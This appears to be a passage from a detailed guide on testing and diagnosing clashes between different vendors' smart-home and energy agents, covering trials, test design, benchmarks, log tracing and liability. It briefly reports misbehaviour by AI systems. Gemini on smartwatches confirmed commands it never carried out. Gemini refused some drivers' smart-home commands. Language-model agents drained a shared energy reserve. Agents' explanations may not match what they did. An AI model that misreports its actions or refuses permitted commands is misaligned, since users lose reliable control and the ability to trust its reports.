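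Ten companies committed to the code of conduct at its launch in April 2024. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches code of conduct for interoperability of energy smart appliances* lists them as Arçelik, Clivet, Daikin, Electrolux, Miele, Mitsubishi Electric, Panasonic, Vaillant, Vestel and Viessmann. They make washing machines, heat pumps and similar goods, the only products the first version covers. ECOS, an environmental group that campaigns on standards, objects that the code is voluntary and leaves out chargers, batteries and solar inverters. It wants the EU to back S2 instead. The Joint Research Centre's *Introduction and status* says a second version will cover chargers, inverters and batteries, and that a committee met in February 2026 to decide on its uses. Until that version takes effect, the code does not cover the equipment involved in the worst of the clashes above.

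### Trials with equipment from several makers

There is little evidence on mixed-vendor homes. The laboratory tests in HTW Berlin's *Stromspeicher-Inspektion 2025* covered 22 home storage systems from 17 manufacturers, but they rated each product's efficiency. A battery could score very well in these tests and still work against a second battery on the same meter.

LF Energy describes a project that came closer to a mixed-vendor home. The software company Seita supplied the energy manager, and other participants built the S2 connections for the devices, which included a heat pump and heat storage. This shows that separate organisations can build the manager's side and the device's side of an S2 connection. LF Energy doesn't report how often clashes occurred or how much the manager reduced them.

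The most informative trial involved only cars. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, recruited owners of 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada, most of them Teslas, and connected the cars to Optiwatt, a third-party app. The app managed charging for 70 of them. Owners of these cars set a departure time and could press "Charge Now" to override the schedule, but lost that day's reward if they did. They overrode it in only 44 of 5,743 managed sessions, so letting owners opt out need not ruin a scheme like this.

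The connection between Tesla and Optiwatt caused more difficulty. For most of the trial, Tesla didn't support outside apps, and its systems blocked Optiwatt's repeated attempts to connect. Owners then had to reset their passwords with both companies. Of the 20 cars that left the managed group, nine were Teslas that dropped out this way. Managed cars were affected most because Optiwatt had to connect to them more often. A home energy manager that depends on a vendor's servers could fail in the same way, and it might lose control of the car on a night when the electricity supply was near its limit.

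Another pilot, OptimizEV, let drivers choose a charging deadline and offered cheaper electricity for later ones. A central system then adjusted each car's power while meeting the deadlines. *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) reports that over 15 months the pilot moved most of the charging to hours of the night when demand was low.

Neither car trial included batteries or heating. No published trial seems to have installed a charger, a battery and a heat pump from competing vendors in occupied homes and compared the results with and without a shared energy manager.

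### Many homes following one price

A house can stay within its own limit and still help overload the street's supply, because networks rely on neighbours using power at different times. Rapson and Shaffer give an example of 24 homes that each draw 2 kW for one hour a day. The group's peak demand is 2 kW if every home uses a different hour, but 48 kW if they all use the same one.

A cheap rate encourages charging at the same hour. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the drivers of one group of 70 cars earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kWh for charging at home between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. or between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. The drivers of 62 cars in a control group got no reward. The researchers grouped the cars in tens as if each group shared one transformer, which supplies a handful of homes. They gave each transformer a daily limit of between 12 and 24 kW and added typical household demand.

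The reward cut overloads in the expensive hours by about 70% but raised them by 133% in the cheap hours. By these estimates, the total overload grew by only about a tenth, because most of it had moved to the cheap hours. The highest demand was the bigger problem, at 24% above the control group's. With managed charging, overloads fell by 66% in the expensive hours and did not change significantly in the cheap hours, and the highest demand was 17% below the control group's.

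The cars and the drivers' choices were real, but the transformers were imaginary and the researchers deliberately made tight limits more common, so the results don't predict how often real equipment would overload. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviews six studies based on field experiments or meter data, including this one, and five found a new peak. At one Danish substation, 76% of the overloads fell in the night hours when prices and ordinary demand were low. The exception was a trial of public charging stations in Utrecht, where the time the network spent congested fell by 21%. Charges there depended on how busy the transformer was, and the operators capped charging in the cheap periods to avoid a delayed peak.

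Home batteries show the same pattern. A British trial with 708 installations in low-income homes offered its cheapest electricity from 2 to 5 a.m. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) reports that demand peaked at 2 a.m., about 40% higher than the evening peak had been before the batteries were installed.

Hirth argues that most simulations exaggerate the danger of many cars charging at once, because they treat the electricity price as fixed. When millions of cars charge in the cheapest hour, the wholesale price in that hour rises and other hours become more attractive. Of 38 simulation studies of electric cars, 34 left out this effect.

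Hirth tested the argument on a model of 100 German homes whose highest demand was 143 kW. Half of the homes then got a car that charged at 11 kW whenever electricity was cheapest, so the cars could draw 550 kW together. With fixed prices, the peak rose by 260%, even after allowing for the cars' extra consumption, but it rose by 5% when prices responded to the charging. In a similar model with home batteries, the peak rose by 83% with fixed prices and fell by 6% with responsive ones.

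These results are consistent with the experiment in Alberta because the tariffs differ. Drivers there had the same cheap hours every night, and the price didn't rise when everyone used them. Hirth's result applies to tariffs that follow the wholesale price hour by hour. It also assumes that electricity suppliers correctly predict how their customers' cars and batteries will respond, though Hirth reports anecdotal evidence that they don't yet.

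The national price also poorly reflects demand on a single street. When Hirth put the cars in only a quarter of the country's local networks, the peak in those networks rose by 78%, because the national price reacted less. Early buyers of electric cars tend to live near one another, so for the next few years many streets may be closer to this case than to the 5% case.

Prices can also create a loop. Suppose thousands of identical batteries find that 3 a.m. is slightly cheaper than 2 a.m., and all move their charging there. Suppliers notice and expect the same the next night, so 3 a.m. becomes the most expensive hour, and the batteries move back to 2 a.m. Hirth explains that charging can flip between hours like this instead of settling. The cause is similar to that of the loop between two controllers on one meter, since every battery corrects the whole difference at the same time.

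Devices can synchronise even without a price signal. *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale* (2025) describes a smart oven that sets its clock over the internet and, when somebody uses the timer, starts a burst of heating at the beginning of every minute. A million ovens with the same software could draw power at the same moments. The maker could prevent this by having each oven start its bursts at a randomly chosen second of the minute.

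## Testing combinations that no single company owns

An owner who has set up locks, command limits and an energy manager can't tell whether they work until all six agents have run in the house together. Software engineers have the same problem with programs made of many parts. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2016) describes a systematic way to choose which combinations to test, and the method suits a house well.

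### Nineteen runs for 240 pairings

The six agents form 15 pairs and 20 groups of three. Suppose each agent has four operating modes.

| Agent | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | silent | carrying out a spoken request | running a routine | making an announcement |
| Heat-pump controller | idle | heating rooms | cooling rooms | heating water |
| Energy manager | no restrictions | saving at peak prices | using cheap power | enforcing the supply limit |
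| Car charger | no car | waiting for cheap hours | charging on schedule | charging at once on the driver's order |
| Security service | off | armed, people asleep | armed, house empty | making the house look occupied |
| Washing machine | off | waiting for cheap hours | heating water | spinning |

Trying every combination would take 4⁶ = 4,096 runs. Each run should last about a day, because prices, daylight and people's routines follow a daily pattern, so the full test would take more than 11 years.

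Pairwise testing requires only that, for any two agents, every mode of one runs alongside every mode of the other at least once. With 15 pairs of agents and four modes per agent, that makes 15 × 4 × 4 = 240 pairings of modes, and each run tests 15 of them.

In a smaller case with three machines, each either on or off, there are eight combinations, but four runs cover every pairing of on/off states for any two machines. As in the earlier example, the heat pump and the washing machine each draw 2 kW, and the charger draws 7 kW.

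| Run | Heat pump | Car charger | Washing machine | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | 0 kW |
| 2 | off | on | on | 9 kW |
| 3 | on | off | on | 4 kW |
| 4 | on | on | off | 9 kW |

For any two machines, all four on-off combinations appear somewhere in the table. Testers call such a table a covering array.

In the six-agent house, any two agents have 16 possible pairings of modes, and each run tests only one of them, so a plan that covers every pairing needs at least 16 runs. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) lists the shortest known plans for many cases. Sixteen runs are enough for five agents with four modes each, but the minimum for six is 19, which takes less than three weeks at one run a day.

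Adding conditions to the plan requires few extra runs. A tester might also vary the weather, the electricity price, who is at home and the state of the internet connection, with four values for each. Ten such factors have more than a million full combinations and 720 pairings of values, but a plan in the tables of Colbourn and colleagues covers all the pairings in 24 runs.

An installer can use a ready-made array published by NIST, the US standards institute, instead of constructing one. These arrays may be slightly longer than necessary. One example that NIST uses to explain the idea has nine rows where eight would be enough.

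Some pairings make no sense, such as a spoken request in an empty house. Deleting a run that contains one could remove the only test of up to 14 other pairings, so testers usually change one agent's mode in that run and then check that every sensible pairing still appears in at least one run.

### What the 19 runs miss

No run in the small table above has all three machines on, which is the one combination that would overload a 10 kW supply. The six-agent plan also misses most three-way combinations of modes, since its 19 runs contain at most 19 × 20 = 380 of the 1,280. Covering all of them would take at least 64 runs, according to Colbourn and colleagues' tables, or about two months. For electricity, it is quicker to add up the loads and test only the groups that could exceed the limit.

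The order in which agents act also matters, as it did when the burglar alarm and the climate service competed for the lock on movement. A tester can cover both orders of every pair in 38 runs by running each configuration twice, the second time starting the agents in reverse order.

Timing adds more runs, because some clashes happen only when two agents read the electricity meter at the same moment. Testing three gaps between readings, such as one second, five minutes and three hours, would bring the total to 114 runs.

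If a vendor updates the car charger and nothing else changes, the tester has to repeat only the 80 pairings that involve it. This saves very little. The charger has 16 pairings with each of the other agents, and each run can test only one of them, so the retest still needs 16 runs. If all six companies updated their agents once a month, retesting would take 96 runs a month, far more than one house could fit in.

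Agents that use language models also need repeated runs, since they can respond differently to identical conditions. A clash that occurs in one run out of ten has a 41% chance of appearing at least once in five runs (1 − 0.9⁵), and it takes 22 runs to raise that to 90%. Reid and colleagues warn in their guide to systems of several language-model agents that even a change to the wording of an agent's instructions effectively creates a different agent. They suggest rewording the instructions without changing their meaning to check whether the results hold.

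### Deciding what counts as a failure

A tester needs to define failure before the first run, or every odd result will be open to argument. The limits below are suggestions, and the residents should set their own.

| Measure | What to record | A possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commands reversed | Every change to a setting, with its time and sender if known | One agent undoes another's change, and the other restores it within an hour |
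| Time outside comfort limits | Temperature in each room, from a separate thermometer | More than 2 degree-hours a day |
| Energy wasted | Whole-house meter and a meter on each large device | More than 5% above the expected total |
| Repeated cycles | The state of every device, minute by minute | The same sequence three times without a resident's involvement |
| Unsafe states | Locks, valves, alarms, camera power and total load | One occurrence |
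| Calls on the resident | Questions, alerts and manual corrections | More than two a day, or any at night except in an emergency |

A degree-hour is one degree outside the limits for one hour. If the residents want at least 19 degrees and the living room is at 17 for two hours, the score is 4.

To detect wasted energy, a tester needs an expected total to compare with actual use. Reid and colleagues recommend measuring how each agent performs alone, and in a house these measurements can be added to give that total. Suppose the house uses 5 kWh a day with every agent off. In separate trials, heating adds 12 kWh, charging the car adds 10 and the washing adds 1, so the expected total is 28 kWh. If the house uses 34 kWh on a day with all the agents running, the same weather and the same results for the residents, 6 kWh is unexplained. A total below 28 kWh would suggest that the agents were helping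 one another save energy.

These measures detect different problems. A heater and an air conditioner that oppose each other all night would produce no reversed commands or repeated cycles, but they would waste energy. Adding the measures into one score would be a mistake, because low electricity use could then offset an unlocked front door.

The tester should rely more on meters and sensors than on the agents' own accounts. A language model can generate a plausible explanation for an action, but Reid and colleagues note that the explanation may not match the process that produced the action.

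### Benchmarks with one agent per home

Researchers already test language-model agents in simulated homes. *SMH-Bench*, from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, has 1,100 tasks in seven categories. They range from direct commands, such as setting one water heater to 45 degrees, to complaints the agent must interpret, such as "the dining room feels like a steamer". Another task is to create a rule that starts the living-room vacuum at 2 p.m. if the kitchen is above 35 degrees. A simulator checks the final state of the home and fails the agent if it changed any device it should have left alone.

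The homes come in three sizes. The simple ones average between five and six devices, and the complex one has 135 devices in 31 rooms. In one of the two test formats, the model receives a full description of the home and answers once. According to the paper's text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.3% in simple homes and 83.8% in the complex one in this format, while Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, scored 73.3% and 46.7%.

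The paper's full results table instead shows a fall from 88.9% to 76.8% for Gemini and from 59.8% to 33.6% for Qwen. The table is more likely to be right, because its figures match the overall averages reported elsewhere in the paper. Either way, the fall is about 12 percentage points for Gemini and 26 for Qwen.

Setting up automations was among the hardest tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71% when it had the full description and 64% when it had to look up the devices itself. Newer models would probably do better. A badly written rule can cause clashes long after the conversation that produced it, because it keeps running.

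*SMH-Bench* can't detect a clash between agents, because only one agent acts in each home. Adding a second would make the scoring unreliable in the format where the agent looks up devices itself, because the checker compares the home before and after the task and would attribute the second agent's changes to the first. The commands listed in the paper also alter only the device that receives them, so a heater would never warm the room enough to start another agent's air conditioner.

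*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing physics. Its simulator follows the Matter standard, can run faster than real time, and includes devices that gradually change the temperature and humidity of the rooms. The researchers tested 18 agents on 600 episodes and found that scheduling was especially hard for the agents, as the *SMH-Bench* team also found. They suggest that an agent could try out its actions in the simulator before carrying them out in a real home.

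HomeBench, an older and larger benchmark, tests whether a model turns instructions into the right device commands. None of the three puts independently built agents in one home. *SimuHome* looks like the best starting point for a benchmark that does, because one agent's action there can affect another by changing the air in a room. But its scoring would have to change. If one agent's task is to keep the bedroom at 20 degrees and another's is to cut the energy bill, each could pass its own test while the temperature went up and down all night.

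### When something in the home breaks

Clashes can also start with a fault elsewhere, such as a false sensor reading or an update that fails halfway. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) used a language model to help write 50 test cases about such failures for agents in Home Assistant, and checked each one by hand. The cases include power cuts, lost cloud services, conflicting sensor readings and updates that need reversing.

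Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez scored six models on 25 of the cases by comparing each model's commands with a list of correct ones. Their F1 measure penalises both missing and unnecessary commands. The four strongest models scored between 77% and 90% on ordinary tasks with several devices, but only between 41% and 49% on the failures. The researchers ran each model in four ways, from a single answer to a loop in which the agent acts, observes the result and reflects on its mistakes. They conclude that agents in loops did better on failures than models answering once, but with so few cases, the margins of error are up to ten percentage points either way, and most of the differences are smaller than that.

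Low scores don't always mean the home would have stayed broken, because an agent could lose points for a workable repair that wasn't on the list. Even so, the results are a good reason to include faults in a test of the six-agent house. No case has a second agent trying to repair the same fault, so a tester could disconnect a thermometer and check whether the heat-pump controller and the voice assistant both try to compensate.

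### Different models sharing one resource

Experiments outside the home more closely resemble a house with agents from several vendors. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put five language models into the same simple game worlds. Two were closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and three were open-source models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families. The models could not exchange messages or see one another's instructions or scores.

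In one game, players earn points by collecting apples, but the apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river. One cooperative agent kept the river clean enough for everybody, which lowered its own score. In the other game, picked apples grow back only while other apples remain nearby, and one cooperative agent could not stop the group from using up the supply.

An energy manager might similarly reduce the load from the devices it controls, only for another company's charger to take the power it had freed. One well-behaved agent therefore does little to protect a supply that every agent can draw on. The comparison is limited, because Guo and colleagues gave all five models the same prompts and tested only three versions of each game. Competing companies would give their agents different goals as well as different models.

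Agents from different brands may use the same model. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs, so a tester should record which model each agent runs on if the vendor discloses it.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used a setting closer to a household battery. Four agents, each instructed to maintain its own electricity supply, shared an energy reserve. Each could store energy privately, contribute to the reserve, draw from it or reduce its own demand. The agents could not communicate and had no instructions to protect the reserve.

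The researchers varied how quickly the reserve refilled. The agents preserved the reserve when their combined demand was no higher than its fastest refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, their early requests averaged 1.21 times what the reserve could replace, and within five to seven rounds it had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest. The agents later faced shortages that they had caused. The researchers calculated that the agents could have sustained the reserve by giving more weight to later rounds.

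All four agents in each run were copies of one model, from the GPT, Gemini or Grok family, so the runs didn't test agents from different vendors together. The reserve also refilled more slowly when nearly empty, as a fishery does, whereas a home battery charges from rooftop solar panels or the grid regardless of how empty it is.

Some conflicts between agents may appear only when power is scarce. Six agents might share power without trouble for three weeks in May, then clash in the first cold week of January. Some test runs should therefore start with the battery nearly empty, the car due to leave early and the house cold.

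### What a certificate covers

The Connectivity Standards Alliance certifies that individual products follow the Matter specification. This conformity testing is valuable because a thermostat that misreads commands would cause trouble in any home. But the thermostat in the living-room dispute would pass, because it correctly accepted both agents' commands.

"Works with" programmes check one product against one company's platform. A heat-pump company that tests its controller with Gemini, as Google (2025) urged in a developer newsletter, learns whether Gemini can operate the controller, but not what happens when another vendor's energy manager is operating it too.

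Testing with more equipment doesn't necessarily reveal conflicts between agents. *Matter Just Underwent a Major Stress Test for Supporting Large-Scale Deployments* (Boever, 2026) reports that the chip maker Silicon Labs set up a Matter network with 200 nodes in an office to test performance and setup at commercial scale. But a network can deliver every message promptly even when two agents' commands undo each other's work. ElaadNL has invited charger makers to test whether their products can exchange energy messages with reference software, which is also a test of communication.

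To test how agents behave in combination, a laboratory would have to put several companies' agents in one building and apply limits like those in the table of failures. If each of the six types of agent had five popular products, there would be 15,625 possible houses, but pairwise design again reduces the number needed. Colbourn and colleagues' tables show that 25 houses are enough to pair every product with every product of the other types. With 19 runs in each house, an independent laboratory could cover every pairing of modes for every pair of products in 475 runs.

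A well-funded laboratory could test these combinations, at least if repeat runs and retests after updates are left out. But the companies that would benefit are competitors, and each could wait for someone else to pay.

### Simulators, laboratory homes and real homes

No single place is suitable for the whole test plan.

| | Simulator | Laboratory home | Monitored real homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can show | Which combinations can clash, including dangerous and rare ones | Whether real devices clash, with real delays and physical effects | How often clashes happen, and whether residents mind |
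| What it can't show | Effects that nobody put into the model | How often clashes happen in ordinary life | The result of deliberately dangerous tests |
| Main practical difficulty | Connecting the vendors' actual agents | Each run takes about a day | Updates and changing habits during the trial |

A simulator is the only practical place to repeat a test hundreds of times, and the right place to test whether a leak detector would shut off the sprinklers during a fire. But many agents run on their vendors' servers and use the real time, weather and electricity prices. A tester can't run such an agent at 60 times normal speed unless its vendor supplies a special version. If the tester writes a stand-in instead, the result depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the product.

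A laboratory home avoids that problem. The tester can install the products as a customer would, then use a heater to warm a room or a robot vacuum to set off a motion sensor. A test can also mix real and dummy devices, as Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez did when they connected an agent to both and left out anything critical. But a lab can't easily reproduce a family that changes its mind, opens windows and forgets which routines it has set up.

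Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, so that early failures do little harm. For the six-agent house, the stages would be as follows.

1. In a simulator, run the 19 configurations in both orders, with repeats and added faults.
2. In an unoccupied laboratory home, repeat the configurations that failed or came close, using the real products.
3. In a few occupied homes, run the agents with tight limits and somebody on call.
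4. In ordinary use, keep monitoring, and repeat the earlier tests after an update.

Reid and colleagues point out that extra supervision in the third stage, the pilot, may hide coordination problems that appear once people stop watching. They also suggest multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor. For example, if agents clashed on 2% of simulated days, a factor of five would give a working estimate of 10%. They offer no standard factor, so the tester has to choose one, with a larger value for a complicated house.

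The assumption that one organisation controls every agent is the hardest part of the method to transfer to homes. The charger company may release a new version between the second and third stages, and some of the laboratory results would then describe an outdated version. The tester should record every software version and, where vendors allow it, postpone updates until the trial ends.

Testers can measure how common clashes are only by monitoring many occupied homes. Suppose one kind of clash happens in a home once every 100 days on average. A 19-day trial in one home would have about a 17% chance of catching it. Monitoring 100 homes for 30 days would produce about 30 cases, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. If no cases occurred in those 3,000 home-days, the tester could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one per 1,000 home-days, provided the homes were typical and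 their results independent.

Researchers could also use the same homes to test a remedy, such as a shared energy manager. Half the homes could start with the manager on and half with it off, and the groups could swap every two weeks. This would separate the manager's effect from differences between families and from changes in the weather.

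## Tracing a clash and settling who must repair it

Even careful testing will miss some clashes, and residents will usually notice only that something keeps going wrong. Suppose the residents of the six-agent house say "good night" to the voice assistant, which runs a routine that switches off the hall lamp. On six of the last ten nights, somebody has found the lamp on again later.

Three of the six agents can switch the lamp: the voice assistant, the energy manager and the security service. The residents or an installer can work through five steps to find the cause.

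1. Rule out a failure of one agent or device on its own.
2. Line up the logs by time.
3. Identify which agent sent each command.
4. Disable the agents one at a time.
5. Reproduce the fault on purpose.

### When one assistant is the whole problem

A lamp that seems to have come back on may never have turned off. McNeal (2026), in *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home*, reported that Gemini on some smartwatches was confirming commands to lights, air conditioners and vacuums without carrying them out. Anyone who heard the confirmation and left the room could reasonably suspect another agent of undoing the command.

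The same report suggests a quick test. Gemini still worked through a phone or a speaker, and the Google Home app still worked on the watch, so a resident can give the command by another route and watch the lamp. If only one route fails, the fault is probably somewhere along it.

Failures in a shared platform can look even more like a dispute between vendors. In October 2026, people couldn't change the colour of lights from several manufacturers, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google Home can once again change smart light colors for you*. Routines and the colour selector in Google's app failed too. The fault was in Google Home, and Google has since released a fix.

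Some bugs in a single company's products look much like particular types of clash. Schenck (2026), in *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs*, describes a bug that set the alarm volume to zero, which a resident might blame on another company's night routine. Google also fixed speakers that apologised for not understanding when nobody had spoken. In a room with two assistants, that could be mistaken for the start of a speech loop.

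A lost connection can look like a missed trigger. *Amazon Alexa was down* (Younker, 2026) reports that Alexa wasn't connecting with Ring, Amazon's home-security brand, during an outage on 23 July 2026. A resident waiting for a doorbell announcement might have wondered which agent had suppressed it.

Google has fixed many of these faults. HelenTech's *Google Home、Gemini for Home の音声認識向上やスマートライトが消えない問題の修正などを展開* (2026) lists a fix from 30 September for smart lights that wouldn't turn off, which is relevant to the hall lamp's owners. Google's release notes (2026) describe earlier work on routines disrupted by other commands and on Gemini's false claims that it couldn't control lights. In November, Google improved the handling of complex commands, according to *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026). *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats,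 and fixes* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google then fixed a fault that made Gemini say nothing was playing when somebody asked it to stop the music.

Problems can continue after a fix. Google said it had repaired the watch fault, but Horne (2026) then reported in *Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* that Gemini had suddenly started refusing some drivers' smart-home commands. It wasn't clear whether the two faults were related.

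Amazon's record is harder to follow. Wilmot (2026) reported a July update meant to make smart homes easier to control in *Alexa+ just got a major free update*. In November, a long-time user with several Echo speakers still turned Alexa+ off after a week, complaining that Amazon had spoiled exactly what used to work well (mobiFlip, *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet*, 2026).

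Residents should therefore note the dates of the fault and of every update. If the lamp works properly after an update to one agent, that agent may have had a bug. But the update may also have changed the agent's timing and hidden a clash, so the lamp is worth checking for a few more weeks.

### The hall lamp, line by line

The residents see the lamp go off and later find it on again, so they collect the logs. Their local time is one hour ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which many servers use.

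| Log | Time as written | Corrected time | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | 22:58:02 | 22:58:02 | Hall lamp off |
| Voice assistant | 22:58:03 | 22:58:03 | Home set to "Away" |
| Heat-pump controller | 22:58:05 | 22:58:05 | Target lowered to 17 degrees |
| Security service | 22:17:40 | 23:17:40 | Hall lamp on |
| Lamp | 23:19:41 | 23:17:41 | State changed to on |

In the uncorrected logs, the security service's command appears 40 minutes before bedtime and seems unrelated to the routine. The service's log is in UTC, and the lamp's clock is two minutes fast. A simple way to find such errors is to switch the lamp by voice at a known time and look for that event in every log.

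The lamp's log doesn't record which agent sent a command. The security service sent an "on" command one second before the lamp turned on. This is good evidence that the service was responsible, but not proof, because another agent could have sent the same command at that moment without logging it.

The next step is to stop the security service from controlling the lamp without switching off the burglar alarm. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez gave their Home Assistant agent a temporary access token that a user could revoke at any time. If every agent has its own token, a resident can disable one agent and leave the others running.

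One quiet night is weak evidence that anything has changed, because the lamp came on during only six nights out of ten and a quiet night already had a 40% chance. If nothing had changed, five quiet nights in a row would have only about a 1% chance (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01), assuming the nights are independent.

The residents then try the other combinations.

| Routine sets the home to "Away" | Security service may switch the lamp | Result |
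|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Lamp comes back on |
| Yes | No | Stays off |
| No | Yes | Stays off |
| No | No | Stays off |

The lamp comes back on only when both agents act, which suggests a clash. If it had also come on in the last row, the residents would have had to check the energy manager, a wall switch or the lamp itself.

To reproduce the fault, they disable the routine, restore the security service's access, and set the home to "Away" by hand on several evenings. The lamp comes on again, which confirms that the setting connects the two agents.

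The residents had asked the assistant to save energy overnight, and it chose "Away" because that setting lowers the heating. The security service takes "Away" to mean the house is empty, so it switches on a different selection of lamps each evening to make the house look occupied. The hall lamp is one of them on about six nights out of ten. Removing either agent would fix the fault, so the removal test can't show which vendor should change its product.

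Disabling agents one at a time can also fail. If two agents would each switch the lamp on, disabling either one leaves the other to do it. The residents would then have to disable every agent that can control the lamp and restore them one by one.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez say that troubleshooting can overwhelm new Home Assistant users, who have to click through status changes and decipher error logs. They suggest that a language-model agent could help to read the logs. The agent should have read-only access, because one that can make changes could itself cause a clash.

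### Documented cases from real homes

Clear field reports of clashes between vendors' agents are scattered, and many reports that look relevant turn out to describe something else.

| Case | Is it a clash between vendors? |
|---|---|
| Home batteries that empty into car chargers | Yes, when different companies control the battery and the charging |
| A Google speaker and an Amazon Echo that kept each other talking | Yes, but people provoked the known cases |
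| Tesla's servers that blocked the charging app Optiwatt | A conflict between two companies' systems, but over access to the car |
| Apple Music playback that failed on Google's speakers | Unclear, because Google hasn't published the cause |
| Lights of several brands that wouldn't change colour | No, Google Home had a fault |
| Alexa's lost connection to Ring | No, it was an outage, and Amazon owns both |

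The battery case is the strongest because companies publish instructions for preventing it. The Apple Music case is encouraging because Google reported in its May 2026 release notes that it had worked with Apple to restore playback. This shows that two competitors can repair a shared fault when both brands are well known and customers notice that the music has stopped.

These reports show that such clashes happen, but not how often. McNeal's article mentions dozens of watch owners on Reddit but gives no count of the people who used Gemini on a watch without trouble. In a poll in Horne's article, 29% of 598 votes called Gemini in the car too chatty and unreliable, but readers chose whether to vote and the question was about opinion.

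The reports also over-represent clashes that people can see or hear. Residents will complain about a lamp that wakes them, but they may never discover that two agents wasted electricity all winter. Others will blame a clash on whichever assistant they spoke to last, and that assistant's vendor may record it as an ordinary bug.

### What a log must contain

The residents could explain the lamp's behavior because the security service accurately recorded its own command. A vendor trying to avoid blame might not share such a record, so the lamp or the platform should keep one too.

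| Field | Entry for the hall lamp | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Time and time zone | 23:17:40, UTC+1 | Puts events in order |
| Commanding agent and version | Security service, 8.2 | Identifies the sender |
| Person or automation | Automation | Shows whether somebody asked for the change |
| Route | Security company's server, platform, lamp | Shows where the command could have changed or failed |
| Cause | Event 4127: home set to "Away" | Links the command to what set it off |
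| Change | Off to on | Shows which earlier command it reversed |
| Result | Lamp confirms it is on | Catches commands that never took effect |

Each command has to carry, all the way to the device, an identifier that names the agent that made the decision, not just the platform that passed the command on.

Home Assistant already provides some of the information needed to trace a clash. It gives each event an identifier and can also record the event that caused it and the user account behind it. An owner who creates a separate account for each outside agent can tell the agents' commands apart, as long as those commands go through Home Assistant. When a vendor's server sends a command straight to a device, Home Assistant shows the resulting change but not what caused it.

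For language-model agents, a log should also include the instruction the agent was following. In the hall-lamp case, the instruction "save energy overnight" explains why the assistant chose "Away".

The five entries for the hall lamp are enough to work out when the residents went to bed, and a month of entries would show when the house was empty. If the six companies shared complete logs, each would have a detailed record of the household's life, including its use of competitors' products.

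Google's developer policies make it even harder for vendors to exchange records. Developers who use its Home APIs must delete the data within ten days of receiving it, and they need Google's written consent before passing it to anyone else. These are sensible privacy rules, but they mean two vendors can't simply compare records three weeks after a fault.

A better arrangement is for the residents to export the logs and decide who receives them. They could send each vendor only the ten minutes of logs around each fault, with codes in place of room names. The times, agent identifiers and causes would have to stay, since nobody could trace the clash without them. The residents should save the logs as soon as something goes wrong.

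### Six candidates for the repair

| Party | Case for making it responsible | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's vendor | One update can correct the agent in every home | The agent may be working as intended, and the vendor can't test it with every other product |
| Device maker | Its device receives every command and could refuse dangerous ones | A lamp has no way to judge which of two harmless commands the residents prefer |
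| Platform | It defines shared settings and carries many of the commands | Some commands bypass it, and it may sell an agent that competes with the others |
| Standards body | A change to the standard can reach every brand | It doesn't run anything in the house, and companies adopt new versions when they choose |
| Installer | It can check the whole combination | Many homes never had one, and vendors change their agents after the visit |
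| Resident | The resident chose the agents and can remove one tonight | The resident has the least information and can't change the software |

Google's policies put most of the duties on outside developers. An integration (a connection between a company's product and Google Home) may not interfere with other integrations. It may change device settings only with the user's knowledge and consent, and the user must be able to reverse the changes easily.

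Those rules settle few clashes. The ban on interference appears under "malicious behavior", beside viruses and stolen passwords. Read literally, it would cover both the security service turning the lamp on and the voice assistant turning it off. The policies contain no test for choosing between two integrations when neither is malicious.

Developers need Google's written approval to use the Home APIs for a program whose main purpose is to save energy by changing settings. They also may not put people's physical safety at risk, and Google's examples include adjusting thermostats or smoke detectors by algorithm. Device makers must require a second check, such as a PIN, before anyone can unlock a door or turn off a camera by voice or through Google's app, though users may later opt out of the check.

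Google can hide or remove an integration that breaks its rules, or close the developer's account. Developers also have to cooperate with Google's investigation after a security breach. Google's rules don't require them to help another vendor trace a clash, and don't provide for compensating the residents. These are one company's rules, so an installer also has to read the terms of every other vendor in the house.

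For the hall lamp, the residents can fix the immediate problem by changing the routine so that it lowers the heating without setting the home to "Away". Whoever defines that setting, usually the platform, should make the lasting repair. It could offer a separate "Night" setting and tell developers that "Away" means nobody is home. The assistant's vendor should then update its agent to distinguish the two. If each vendor just adds an exception for the other's product, the same clash will return when the residents buy a different alarm.

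If a clash is dangerous, such as when an agent can cut the power to a smoke detector, both companies should act at once, without waiting to agree on whose mistake it was.

### The EU rules from 9 December 2026

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985, affects who must pay when a clash damages something. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for countries to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A heat pump sold in 2024 stays under the old rules. But a major software change can make a product count as new, so replacing the assistant on an old speaker might bring the speaker under the new rules.

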